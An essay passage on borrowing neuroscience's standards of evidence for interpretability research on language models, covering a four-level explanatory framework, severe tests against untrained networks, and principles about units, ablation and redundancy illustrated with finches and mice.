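Interpretability researchers could also borrow neuroscientists' standards for drawing conclusions without borrowing the conclusions. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, begin with a mistake common in both fields, which is to treat finding a part that affects a behaviour as explaining the behaviour. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits help process speech, but they understood the circuits' functions better only after proposing specific computational steps.

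Vilas and colleagues therefore recommend explaining a behaviour at four levels. Besides Marr's three, they include a level of primitives, the basic operations from which a system builds its algorithms. Their example is a model that completes "The capital of France is". At the computational level, the model receives a subject (France) and a relation (capital), and has to supply the missing attribute (Paris). One proposed algorithm raises the scores of words associated with each, adds the scores and picks the highest. A simplified version with invented numbers looks like this:

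| | Paris | Cheese | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised by "France" | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Raised by "capital" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | 2 |

A possible primitive is a key–value memory, in which a key detects a pattern, such as a mention of France, and a value adds associated information. At the implementation level, the keys and values could be weights in the layers that contain the model's units. If so, researchers should find that some weights into a layer respond strongly to a subject like France, and that the matching weights out of it promote the subject's attributes.

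Vilas and colleagues want such predictions to face severe tests, meaning tests that a wrong explanation would probably fail. A researcher should ask how likely the method would be to show that the proposed mechanism is absent if it were. One simple check is to run the same analysis on an untrained network. If the analysis finds the mechanism there too, much as one found activity in the salmon's brain, then finding it in the trained network is little evidence for the explanation.

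Hu and colleagues offer five principles and warn that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it. Their first principle, which bears directly on the dispute over neurons and populations, is to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and check it against neighbouring levels. Researchers who find a selective unit should ask whether the rest of the population carries the same information, and those who find a pattern across a population should ask whether a few units would be enough. The next principle is to separate the information a system contains from the information it uses. In people, for example, researchers can decode the category of a seen object from many visual areas, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

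The third principle distinguishes having an effect from having a particular role. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with zebra finches that stop singing properly when researchers silence a brain region but recover after permanent damage to it. They explain that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits downstream, so the immediate effect does not isolate the region's own function. Ablating part of an artificial network can mislead similarly, because later parts may receive activity unlike anything they received in training. Self-repair can cause the opposite error by hiding the ablated part's importance. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what a part is supposed to do, then predicting which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged.

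These rules are worth adopting because they prevent errors that can occur in studying any complex system. The case for them does not depend on neuroscience's success, since Vilas and colleagues acknowledge that many neuroscientists also settle for finding a part that has an effect.

Experiments in mice illustrate Hu and colleagues' fourth principle, which concerns how parts work together. During the delay before a mouse makes a planned movement, activity in the motor cortex on both sides of its brain predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, the two might back each other up, or each might depend on the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both, it did not return before the delay ended. The two sides therefore seem to back each other up, with one able to restore the other. Researchers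 could similarly test two attention heads in a language model by ablating each head separately and then both together. If the model performed well with either head ablated but badly with both ablated, the heads would probably be backing each other up. This conclusion would not depend on the language model resembling a mouse's brain.
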